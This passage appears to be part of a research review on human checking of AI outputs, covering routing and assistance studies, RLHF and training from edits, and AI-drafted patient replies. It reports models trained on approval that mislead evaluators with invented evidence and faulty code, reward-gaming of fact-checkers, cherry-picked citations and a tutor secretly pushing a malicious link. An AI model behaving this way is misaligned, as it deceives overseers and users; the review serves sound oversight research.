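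The paper calls this over-reliance, and people did adopt a suggestion 61% of the time when the model was wrong. But they did no worse on those items than people without help, so most of them probably didn't give up a correct answer of their own. The assistance gave people the benefit of the model's correct answers but didn't help them find its mistakes.

Their other method had the model split each question into smaller ones and ask people only about those where its confidence was below 80%. This seemed to help with questions that require looking up several separate facts, though the samples were small. All 17 of its answers about the suspicious conversations were wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The model split the task into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was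 behaving suspiciously.

Shi and colleagues adapted both methods. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Overall human accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with the three answers and to 64.5% with the divided tasks. The fall in the catch rate that Illingworth reported doesn't show in these averages because people did better when the model was right.

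| Assistance | Human accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Sonnet | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Task divided by Gemini | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

In one item, for example, an assistant had answered a question about eating disorders as if the user were male. When asked for the user's gender, it then said it had no information about it. All three unaided raters correctly called this reply deceptive. The three assisted raters saw both a reason to think the reply was truthful and the argument that it contradicted the earlier answer, and two of them called it honest.

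These comparisons are observational. The researchers recruited for each condition separately in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. On two factual datasets, the models also gave worse help than they could have, because they could search the web when the researchers measured their accuracy but not when assisting people. On one of these datasets, Sonnet's three answers lowered human accuracy by 26 points. The fall in corrections is still plausible, since Jain and colleagues found the same pattern among groups drawn from a single pool of raters.

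Routing makes this kind of assistance less worthwhile. The router usually keeps the model's answer when it is right, so it hardly matters that assisted people would agree with it. When the model is wrong, only the human answer can correct it. After routing, Sonnet's three answers provided little benefit on items the model got right, but accuracy was still 7.2 points lower on items it got wrong. For the divided tasks, the remaining loss was 1.7 points, which could be chance.

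### When to automate and what to show

The studies so far tried particular designs and measured how well they worked. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, show how to calculate the best design from a single curve. Their method applies most simply to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false. The AI gives a calibrated probability x that the statement is true. They define:

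V(x) = the probability that a person judges the statement correctly after seeing x

If nobody checks the statement, the system calls it true when x is above 50% and false when x is below 50%. It is then right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best accuracy available for a statement with estimate x is therefore:

W(x) = the largest of V(x), x and 1 − x

If the AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, and people who see that figure judge such statements correctly 90% of the time, the system should decide by itself. If the AI's estimate is 50% and people are right 70% of the time, a person should decide.

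A person who weighed all the evidence correctly would never be less accurate than the AI, because they could always follow its estimate. In this framework, automation improves accuracy only because real people sometimes give the AI's estimate too little weight.

The curve also determines how precise an estimate to show the person. For example, two equally common groups of statements might have estimates of 50% and 70%. The system could show each estimate exactly, or show 60% for all of them. If people are right 70% of the time when they see 50%, and 76% of the time when they see 70%, exact estimates give an average accuracy of 73%. Showing 60% is worse if people who see it are right 71% of the time. Exact estimates are at least as accurate on average whenever the curve is convex, meaning that the average of two points on it is never below the curve between them.

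The curve could have a different shape. People might stop making an effort when they see a fairly confident estimate, which would make V(x) dip in places. Hiding some of the AI's confidence could then improve accuracy.

All this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. A figure of 70% must have the same effect whether it is the AI's exact estimate or an average of statements rated 50% and 90%. If so, researchers can measure V(x) once and predict the accuracy of untested designs. Agarwal and colleagues tested this assumption in two stages, paying participants online to judge statements from a fact-checking database. Each screen showed a statement, a probability from GPT-4o and a link to a Google search. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right.

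In the first stage, people saw GPT-4o's estimate for every statement, and the resulting curve was roughly convex. At the ends of the curve, where GPT-4o was confident, people were right less often than its estimate alone would have been. In the second stage, each participant judged eight statements under each of five policies, in random order.

| Who judges statements on which the AI is confident | What people see | Result |
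|---|---|---|
| The AI | Exact estimate | Best |
| The AI | No individual estimate | Not measurably worse than the best |
| People | Exact estimate | Best of the policies without automation |
| People | One of three signals, like a traffic light | Not measurably worse than the exact estimate |
| People | No individual estimate | Significantly worse than with an estimate |

The predictions from the first stage came within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy for all five policies. One policy was the same as in the first stage, so it was a weaker test than the others. The agreement is still impressive because people don't behave exactly as the theory assumes.

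Showing people the AI's estimate helped when they judged every statement, but added almost nothing once the AI had decided the statements it was confident about. An estimate is most useful when it is close to 0% or 100%, and the statements left for people had estimates nearer the middle, which are of little use. The quotations in the study by Jain and colleagues could still help newcomers with uncertain sentences, because a quotation contains evidence that a probability doesn't.

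Unlike most checkers described so far, participants here followed the AI too little. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own judgment, rather than to distrust of the AI. A bare percentage produced less over-reliance than a written explanation does, perhaps because it gives the reader no argument to be persuaded by. People made less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly affected the quality of their judgments.

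With GPT-4o, the best mix of people and AI was significantly more accurate than full automation. The researchers then calculated the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. That policy would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller share than with GPT-4o, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

That result is calculated from the old curve and the new model's estimates. No one judged statements alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. The calculation assumes that people do as well on statements the newer model is uncertain about as they did on those GPT-4o was uncertain about. They may well do worse, because statements that are hard for a better model are probably harder for people too. In that case, the benefit from human judgment would be even smaller than calculated.

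### Why the gains differ

Measured in the same way, as the improvement over always using the AI, the first three studies differ less than their headlines suggest.

| Study | AI alone | People alone | With routing to unaided people | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% | 1.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | 0.4 points |
| Shi and colleagues, with Sonnet | 67.0% | 64.6% | 67.9% | 0.9 points |

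The 1.6 points are probably slightly inflated because the cutoff was chosen on the same sentences. The remaining difference has more to do with the kind of items that had low confidence. In the fact-checking study, people were clearly better than the model on these sentences, by 71.3% to 60.5%. On the least confident items in the study by Xu and colleagues, the human majority was right 35.2% of the time and the model 37.7%. Those questions were hard for both people and the model, so sending them to people achieved little.

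Shi and colleagues found both patterns in one study. Disagreement among Sonnet's five answers was a good reason to ask a person on cultural knowledge questions but a bad one on reasoning puzzles. They looked at items where the five answers were divided and either people or Sonnet, but not both, were right. On the cultural knowledge questions, people were right in 33 of these cases and Sonnet in 17. On the reasoning puzzles, people were right in 11 and Sonnet in 17.

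Calibration is only part of the explanation, because a score can be well calibrated on average and still mislead on a particular task. Shi and colleagues adjusted their scores using several datasets together, which made stated confidence closely match accuracy across the datasets as a whole. Within single datasets, the two still typically differed by 14 to 18 percentage points. Routing answers for one task, as the fact-checking router does, is easier than applying a single rule to puzzles, trivia and robot instructions.

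Overlap between human and AI errors explains some of the weak result from Xu and colleagues, whose participants were 19 points less accurate than the model and could correct relatively few of its mistakes. It doesn't explain the result from Shi and colleagues, where human answers could have helped but the routers failed to identify the right cases. Their people and models were about equally accurate, and the correlation between human and AI correctness was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models. Steyvers and colleagues found that people and image classifiers complement each other under these conditions.

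The benefit of routing may depend most on the subject matter. On factual questions that require web searches, routing raised Sonnet's accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%, compared with a gain of 0.9 points across all the tasks that Shi and colleagues tested. Xu and colleagues also saw one of their larger gains on questions from this source, from 86.7% to 88.3%, though that is only about three more correct answers. When a model lacks a fact, its answers will often vary between attempts, and a person can look the fact up. But a model that misreads a deceptive message tends to misread it the same way each time, so its confidence stays high. Even on factual questions, routing made no clear difference for Gemini 3 Flash, which already got 89.2% of the same kind of questions right.

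Anyone who sends only uncertain answers to people therefore needs to know how often the model's confident answers are wrong on their own task. Measuring this requires people to also check a random sample of the confident answers, because the uncertain ones don't include these errors.

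## Training experiments: teaching models from human verdicts on their answers

When a checker corrects a draft, the reader gets a better answer. If the developer also trains the model on that correction, later drafts may improve, including those that nobody checks. But training on verdicts also passes the checker's mistakes on to the model.

### From verdicts to scores

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls the dominant way to align a language model with human goals. People compare answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that people will prefer answer A to answer B:

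chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. Once trained, the model can score any number of answers without a person reading them.

Developers use the scores in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the answering model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the answering model close to its starting point, because it could otherwise drift towards answers that score well only because of flaws in the reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged answering model writes, say, 64 answers, and the system shows the one with the highest score. Another method, direct preference optimization, trains the answering model on the compared pairs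 without a reward model.

### What one edit can teach

An edit is also a comparison, because the checker presumably thinks the new text is better than the old. Suppose the checker of the Eiffel Tower answer changes the height from 324 metres to 330. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three training signals that a developer can take from such an edit.

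| Signal | In this example |
|---|---|
| Preference pair | "It opened in 1889 and is 330 metres tall" beats "It opened in 1889 and is 324 metres tall" |
| Text to imitate | "It opened in 1889 and is 330 metres tall" |
| Cost of the draft | The size of the edit, here two digits |

These signals have different weaknesses. If the draft had also given the wrong year and the checker had missed it, imitation would teach the model that year, but the preference pair would not, because the error appears in both answers. Measuring how much the checker typed gives less weight to correcting one digit in a drug dose than to rewording a sentence. An approved draft yields no pair, but it becomes text to imitate and counts as needing no edits. In the patient-message experiment, every faulty draft that a physician sent unedited would have counted as a perfect answer.

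Misra and colleagues recommend training several versions of the model on different signals, then shifting towards whichever version users edit least. In two writing tasks, this worked better than relying on a single signal, though the users were simulated.

Training a model on clinicians' edits can teach it to invent facts, even when the edits are correct. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 patient visits for which an AI product had drafted notes from recorded conversations. It estimates that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contain at least one addition that the model's inputs don't support. A clinician might add a blood result that arrived after the visit. A model trained on that note learns to include a blood result, and may invent one when it has none.

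Real edits of this kind aren't public, so the researchers tested the danger with simulated edits, using 5,821 hospital stays from a public database. Three small open models drafted summaries, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match what the patient's clinician had written. Training on the raw edits brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' but added unsupported content. Removing edits that were unsupported or reflected personal style before training kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported content. The simulated edits added a lot of missing detail, probably more than a busy clinician would, so the size of the effect in real use is uncertain.

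### A test of truthful answers

Early language models learned only by imitating text, much of it wrong. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered, "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

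The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better. Lin and colleagues concluded that training models on something other than imitation was more promising than making them bigger.

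The test counts "No comment" as truthful because it makes no false claim, so a model could score 100% by never answering. The researchers therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative. GPT-3's answers were both true and informative 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person's. The researchers had kept many questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so these scores are a poor guide to how often it was wrong on ordinary questions.

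### WebGPT and GopherCite

People can't reward true answers if they can't recognize them, and the raters in the Gemini experiment often misjudged factual sentences. Two research teams tried to make true answers easier to recognize by having the model quote its sources.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links and save passages, then had to write an answer that cited them. It first learned from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train a reward model.

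Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The best version chose the highest-scoring of 64 answers. Raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. A model trained only to imitate people would not be expected to beat them, so the comparisons seem to have helped. Choosing from 64 answers helped more than reinforcement learning did. Raters preferred the chosen answers to those from imitation alone 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning.

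On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, which was based on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. GopherCite gave a single quotation from a web page with each answer, and the software forced the quotation to match the page word for word. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation alone was enough to show that the answer was true. The researchers kept only raters who mostly agreed with the researchers' own judgments, and trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs.

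| Questions | Good answers, first attempt | Good answers, best version | Best version, answering about 70% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Requests for explanations | 36% | 67% | 80% |

A good answer here is both plausible and supported. The first attempt comes from a model trained only to imitate well-rated examples. The test sets were small (115 and 121 questions), and the researchers had filtered them to suit the task.

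The last column shows selective prediction, using the reward model's score instead of the answering model's confidence. The system replied "I don't know" if the score was too low. Out of 100 short questions, it would go from 80 good answers and 20 bad ones to about 63 good and 7 bad. Declining 30 questions removes 13 bad answers but also 17 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if a bad answer does more harm than a missing one.

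### Supported is not the same as true

GopherCite did much worse on TruthfulQA. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative, compared with 21.2% for Gopher without the extra training. Its answer to a question about what drinking Red Bull gives you was "wings", with a quote from a page about the company's slogan. For a question about what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it output that they burn the houses, citing the plot of *Fahrenheit 451*.

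The raters' comments suggest they knew such answers were false. Part of the problem is that GopherCite always had to quote something, and few web pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings. It did better on the question of how much of the brain people use, because many articles correct that myth.

WebGPT's raters were told to consider whether a source was trustworthy, which may explain some of its higher score, though the two teams tested their models differently. Even so, WebGPT's answer to one TruthfulQA question was that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues warn that their method gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing. Checkers can't detect this by confirming that each quotation supports its claim, because the answer omits the contrary evidence.

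### When training rewards what looks right

Training a model on people's approval can make it better at producing the kinds of wrong answers they approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small open models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. Before and after training, 45 evaluators judged the answers, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

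Training made evaluators approve more answers but barely made the answers more correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by 24.1 percentage points on the stories (from 41% to 65%) and 18.3 points on the programs (from 30% to 48%). The trained models backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

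The experiment has serious problems, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the software had cut the stories so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was right.

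Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, whose inputs were also sometimes cut off.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who defend their setup as realistic because human raters don't have time to read long sources either. That is a fair point about some rating work, and the fall in the catch rate still measures how people judged those answers. But the result applies mainly to training in which the grader can't check the answer, so it is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has an effect this large. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, models trained on actual correctness misled evaluators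 far less often.

Some separate evidence suggests that training can raise approval of a model's answers while making them less honest. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to over 80%. On a test about marketplace products, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

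### Training answers that people can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder for people to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained OpenAI models on school mathematics, where software can compare the final answer with a known solution. A model rewarded only for being right became much more accurate, but its written solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than solutions from before the training.

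The researchers then trained two models against each other in rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect ones that do.
3. The next verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, which makes it harder to fool.

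By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as solutions from before training, and more of the helpful solutions were correct. But the prover was less accurate than the model trained only to be right, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

When people check and correct a model's drafts, a less accurate model can be the better choice if its answers are easier to check. Suppose one model is 95% accurate but so hard to follow that checkers fix only 20% of its errors, while another is 93% accurate and checkers fix 60% of its errors. If checkers spoil no correct answers, the final accuracy is 96.0% with the first model and 97.2% with the second.

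*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by having one model solve problems and training another to rewrite the solutions so they are easier to check. The rewriting improved legibility without reducing accuracy, but the researchers have not yet measured the improvement with human readers. Both methods also rely on problems with known answers, so they are hard to apply to something like a disputed question in history.

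### Better labels and automatic fact-checkers

Another option is to improve the verdicts. Quotations give raters a narrower question to answer, and OpenAI built CriticGPT to help raters notice more errors. Experts may help too, though their labels need checking as much as anyone's. A review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that most major RLHF papers don't report how well their raters agreed. In data analyzed in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), identical content received ratings across the entire scale, so some recorded preferences may be mostly noise.

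Because experts are expensive, *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) proposes giving them only the cases on which several models disagree. This saves effort, but as with other routing methods, the experts never see errors that all the models share.

Software can also replace the human grader. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each one and has a language model judge whether the results support it. The researchers cut the time VeriScore takes to grade an answer from two minutes to under five seconds.

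Rewarding only the share of supported claims didn't work. An answer with one claim, correctly supported, scores 100%, while an answer with 48 supported claims out of 50 scores 96%, so the model learned to say less. Rewarding detail as well had its own loophole. Asked who Leon Wildes is, the model said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The final reward therefore had three parts:

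reward = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·B

F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. Training with this reward cut the rate of unsupported claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points over six tests and produced an average of 23% more supported claims.

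The slower, original version of VeriScore also did the final grading, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what VeriScore accepts. VeriScore also measures whether web pages support a claim, so the Red Bull problem remains.

Other projects change the basis for grading. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces live searches with a prepared checklist of facts and a reward model for truthfulness, so training takes fewer resources. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards the model for each reasoning step that the evidence supports, as well as for a correct final answer.

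### How much people still label

AI companies still use human labels widely, but nobody outside them knows how many they use. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most AI providers rely heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), training now often includes synthetic data generated from written principles, but human feedback remains central.

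Some developers collect no new labels. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes its scores from an existing open reward model and looks for prompts in public collections of preference data. Human verdicts, including mistaken ones, can therefore keep shaping new models long after they were given.

Cost is a strong reason to use fewer people. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human comparison costs about $1.30, while generating and labeling one with open models costs one or two cents. They trained three small models on each kind of data. At equal budgets of up to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data on helpfulness. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models did better on helpfulness than their best versions trained on synthetic data, but none did on summarization. Splitting the money between the two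 sources generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

The researchers measured success by having another language model pick the better answer. Its choices matched those of two human raters 66% to 78% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. But neither the model nor the raters had to look anything up, so an answer with a wrong date can still win the comparison.

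## Deployed systems: AI-drafted replies to patients

In April 2023, Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, announced a pilot in which AI drafts replies to patients' messages. According to the American Society of Nephrology's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, many US health systems have since rolled the feature out broadly. Hospitals hoped it would relieve clinicians whose inboxes had filled up during the COVID-19 pandemic. Unlike most of the experiments described so far, these systems serve real patients, so an error that a clinician misses can reach a patient.

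### From message to reply

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, used AI in 2024 to draft replies to messages sent through its website, such as a patient asking whether a sore elbow needs an X-ray. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted each message into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, which added details from the patient's chart, such as age, allergies, medications and upcoming appointments. GPT-4 then wrote the draft.

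The clinician sees the message and the draft together and clicks either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply", then edits the text and sends it. In Groningen, clinicians couldn't send a draft directly and had to review it first, though requiring an extra click doesn't ensure that anyone reads the draft.

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, studied a similar system at UC San Diego. Replies that started from an AI draft carried a notice that the physician had "reviewed and edited" the text. The software added this notice by default, so it isn't evidence of how carefully anyone checked.

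### What the audit log records

Most of what we know about these systems comes from audit logs, which timestamp each action in the health-record software. If a physician selects a message at 9:00:00, clicks "Start with Draft" at 9:00:31 and sends the reply at 9:01:36, Tai-Seale and colleagues would count 31 seconds of reading and 65 seconds of replying.

These times are approximate. A phone call during either task counts as reading or writing time, so the Groningen study excluded reading times above ten minutes and writing times above six. Reading time also starts from the last time the physician selected the message, so if the physician reads it, looks something up in the chart and then selects it again, the recorded time omits the lookup, which may have been the most important part of the check.

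Clicking the button to start a reply from the AI draft doesn't reliably show that a clinician used the draft. Clinicians in Groningen started 529 of 919 replies (58%) from the draft, but only 227, or 25% of the total, passed a low threshold for similarity to it. The other 302 may include accidental clicks. But on a second measure of shared wording, they had a median overlap of 58% with the draft, compared with 16% for replies started from a blank page, so some of the drafts that seem discarded probably did shape the answer.

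Hospitals can log the draft and the sent message and count the words that changed, but this doesn't show whether the message was correct. A clinician can rewrite half of a correct draft or leave a wrong dose in place.

### The randomized study at UC San Diego

The strongest evidence on how drafts affect physicians' time comes from Tai-Seale and colleagues, who in 2023 randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get GPT-4 drafts immediately or after three weeks. They also compared the volunteers with 70 physicians in the same departments who had not volunteered. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies and classes only this one as a randomized controlled trial.

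Across 10,679 replies, access to AI drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and made replies 17.9% longer. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance. For a typical reply, that means about six more seconds of reading and perhaps four fewer of writing. The researchers designed the study to detect a 20% saving in time, but that large a saving in writing time is unlikely, since the uncertainty range ran from a 16.6% decrease to a 6.2% increase.

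Drafts may not have been the only reason that volunteers read more slowly, even though the statistical model allows for trends shared by all groups. The estimated increase in reading time draws on all three groups, including the physicians who never volunteered. In the first three weeks, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds in the group with drafts, but it also rose from 25 to 29 seconds in the group still waiting for them.

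Two examples in the paper help explain why drafts didn't save much time. In both, the draft saved some typing but left the medical work to the physician. One draft included a promise that the physician would review the patient's records to see whether more lab tests were needed. The physician had to do that review, and replaced the promise with the answer that probably none were. Another draft suggested that a patient with elbow pain might need an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept only the first sentence, about the patient's knee, and explained that an examination should come first.

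Some physicians liked having a kind opening already written, while others found the tone too nice. One participant was enthusiastic but reported "worry about inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload".

### Less strain, but no less time

In a five-week pilot at Stanford in the summer of 2023, 162 clinicians received GPT-4 drafts of replies to patients. On average, they used the draft for 20% of the replies that had one. Logged reading and writing times did not change. But in surveys before and after the pilot, average task load fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4.

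Exhaustion fell by a sixth during the pilot, in which the average clinician used only about nine drafts, or fewer than two a week. Editing a draft may plausibly be less tiring than writing a reply, even when it takes just as long, but it's hard to see how so few drafts could have had such a large effect. The pilot had no comparison group, and only 73 clinicians completed both surveys. Enthusiasm for a new tool, or an easier few weeks at work, could account for some of the improvement.

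Use of the drafts varied a lot by role. Clinical pharmacists in primary care used 44% of their drafts, while physicians and other practitioners in the same clinics used 15%, though there were only eight pharmacists. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a longer pilot in which response time fell by 13 seconds on average, with support staff saving 23 seconds and clinicians only 3. This difference may be because support staff handle more of the routine requests for which a standard reply is good enough.

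### Drafts for messages that get no reply

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), the largest of these log studies, analyzed how 75 professionals in a New York health system used drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. They used 19.4% of drafts, and use rose from 12% to 20% as the developers improved the prompts. The study found a small time saving, but many drafts were wasted because the system wrote one for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply.

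NYU Tandon's announcement of the same study, *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, gives median response times of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without, which is the saving of about 7% that the study reports. But clinicians chose when to use a draft, and probably did so more often for simple messages, which might have been faster to answer anyway.

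Even if drafts caused the whole 24-second difference, the time spent reading unused drafts could cancel out the saving. If the 19.4% is a share of replies, as in the Stanford pilot, then about 20 of every 100 messages get a reply and about 4 of those replies start from a draft. At 24 seconds each, that saves 96 seconds. Clinicians would lose all of it if they spent one second on each of the 96 unused drafts.

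Nobody knows how often clinicians read the drafts. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading both the patient's message and the draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. To reduce this extra reading, the researchers recommend generating drafts only for messages that are likely to need one.

The Groningen results show the same trade-off for individual replies. Clinicians who kept a meaningful part of the draft spent less time writing than those who started from a blank page (a median of 74 seconds, compared with 88), but they had first spent more time reading (53 seconds, compared with 34).

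| Deployment | Drafts used | Time |
|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego, 2023 | – | Reading 21.8% longer, writing not clearly changed |
| Stanford, 2023 | 20% | No clear change |
| New York, 2023–24 | 19.4% | 331 seconds with a draft, 355 without |
| Groningen, 2024 | 58%, or 25% if clinicians had to keep enough of the text | 153 seconds with a draft they kept, 157 without |

Other early deployments fit this pattern. Hu and colleagues list one in which clinicians used 12% of drafts, and another in which use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses. In the second deployment, clinicians used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and also found low use in live pilots, almost universal editing and inconsistent time savings. Most of those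 studies used simulated or anonymized messages, so the evidence from working inboxes is limited.

### Drafts that could have harmed patients

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation in which six radiation oncologists answered messages from invented cancer patients in 2023, first by themselves and then by editing GPT-4's drafts. The physicians judged that sending the draft unedited would risk severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and death in one. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* adds that 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing.

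The 7.1% is the share of GPT-4's drafts that were dangerous before anyone corrected them, not the share of messages reaching patients that are dangerous. Checkers have to catch those drafts, and in the planted-error simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

Chen and colleagues also found that the drafts changed what physicians told their patients. The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited replies 160. The edited replies were much closer in content to the drafts than to the physicians' own replies. Different physicians' replies to the same patient also became more alike. That could be an improvement, since the drafts included more education and advice on what to do if things got worse. But the drafts were less likely to include instructions to come in, and the researchers suspect that physicians adopted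 GPT-4's assessment of the case along with its wording.

Newer systems write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) compared Epic's drafts with those from two systems that the Mayo Clinic manages, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six clinicians rated the drafts without knowing which system wrote each one. The drafts answered 51 messages from January to March 2026 that required clinical judgment. The clinicians judged that about 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, compared with about 70% for the other two systems.

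The comparison can't show how much of this came from the models themselves, because the Mayo systems could also retrieve more of the patient's record and had less restrictive prompts. Still, clinicians would probably use more than a fifth of such drafts, so the figures from 2023 and 2024 may be a poor guide to current systems.

The improvement was smaller for correctness than for completeness and empathy. All three systems told one patient with prostate cancer to repeat a blood test every six months, which was wrong for that patient. One Gemini draft mentioned a medication that wasn't in the patient's chart. Cao and colleagues did not count errors systematically or measure editing time, so a rating of "no editing required" is only the clinician's impression.

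### What 146,000 conversations measured

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that editing AI drafts can take longer than writing replies from scratch, along with an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. The study, which was widely publicized, did not measure how long either task took.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) used 144,000 of the conversations as training data and tested the models on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. For each test message, the researchers compared a model's draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently. No clinician received the drafts in a working inbox, and the hospital network did not allow the researchers' models to answer live messages.

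A second model, a version of Llama 3 trained for this purpose, looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the draft. This gives two figures. Precision (P) is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall (R) is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The researchers combine them into one score:

edit-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has four, and two of them match. Precision is 20% and recall is 50%, so the score is 0.29. Seegmiller and colleagues would interpret this as a 29% reduction in editing, assuming that adding a sentence and deleting one take equal effort. The clinician would write two sentences instead of four, but would also have to read ten and delete eight. Whether that saves time depends on how quickly the clinician can decide what to delete.

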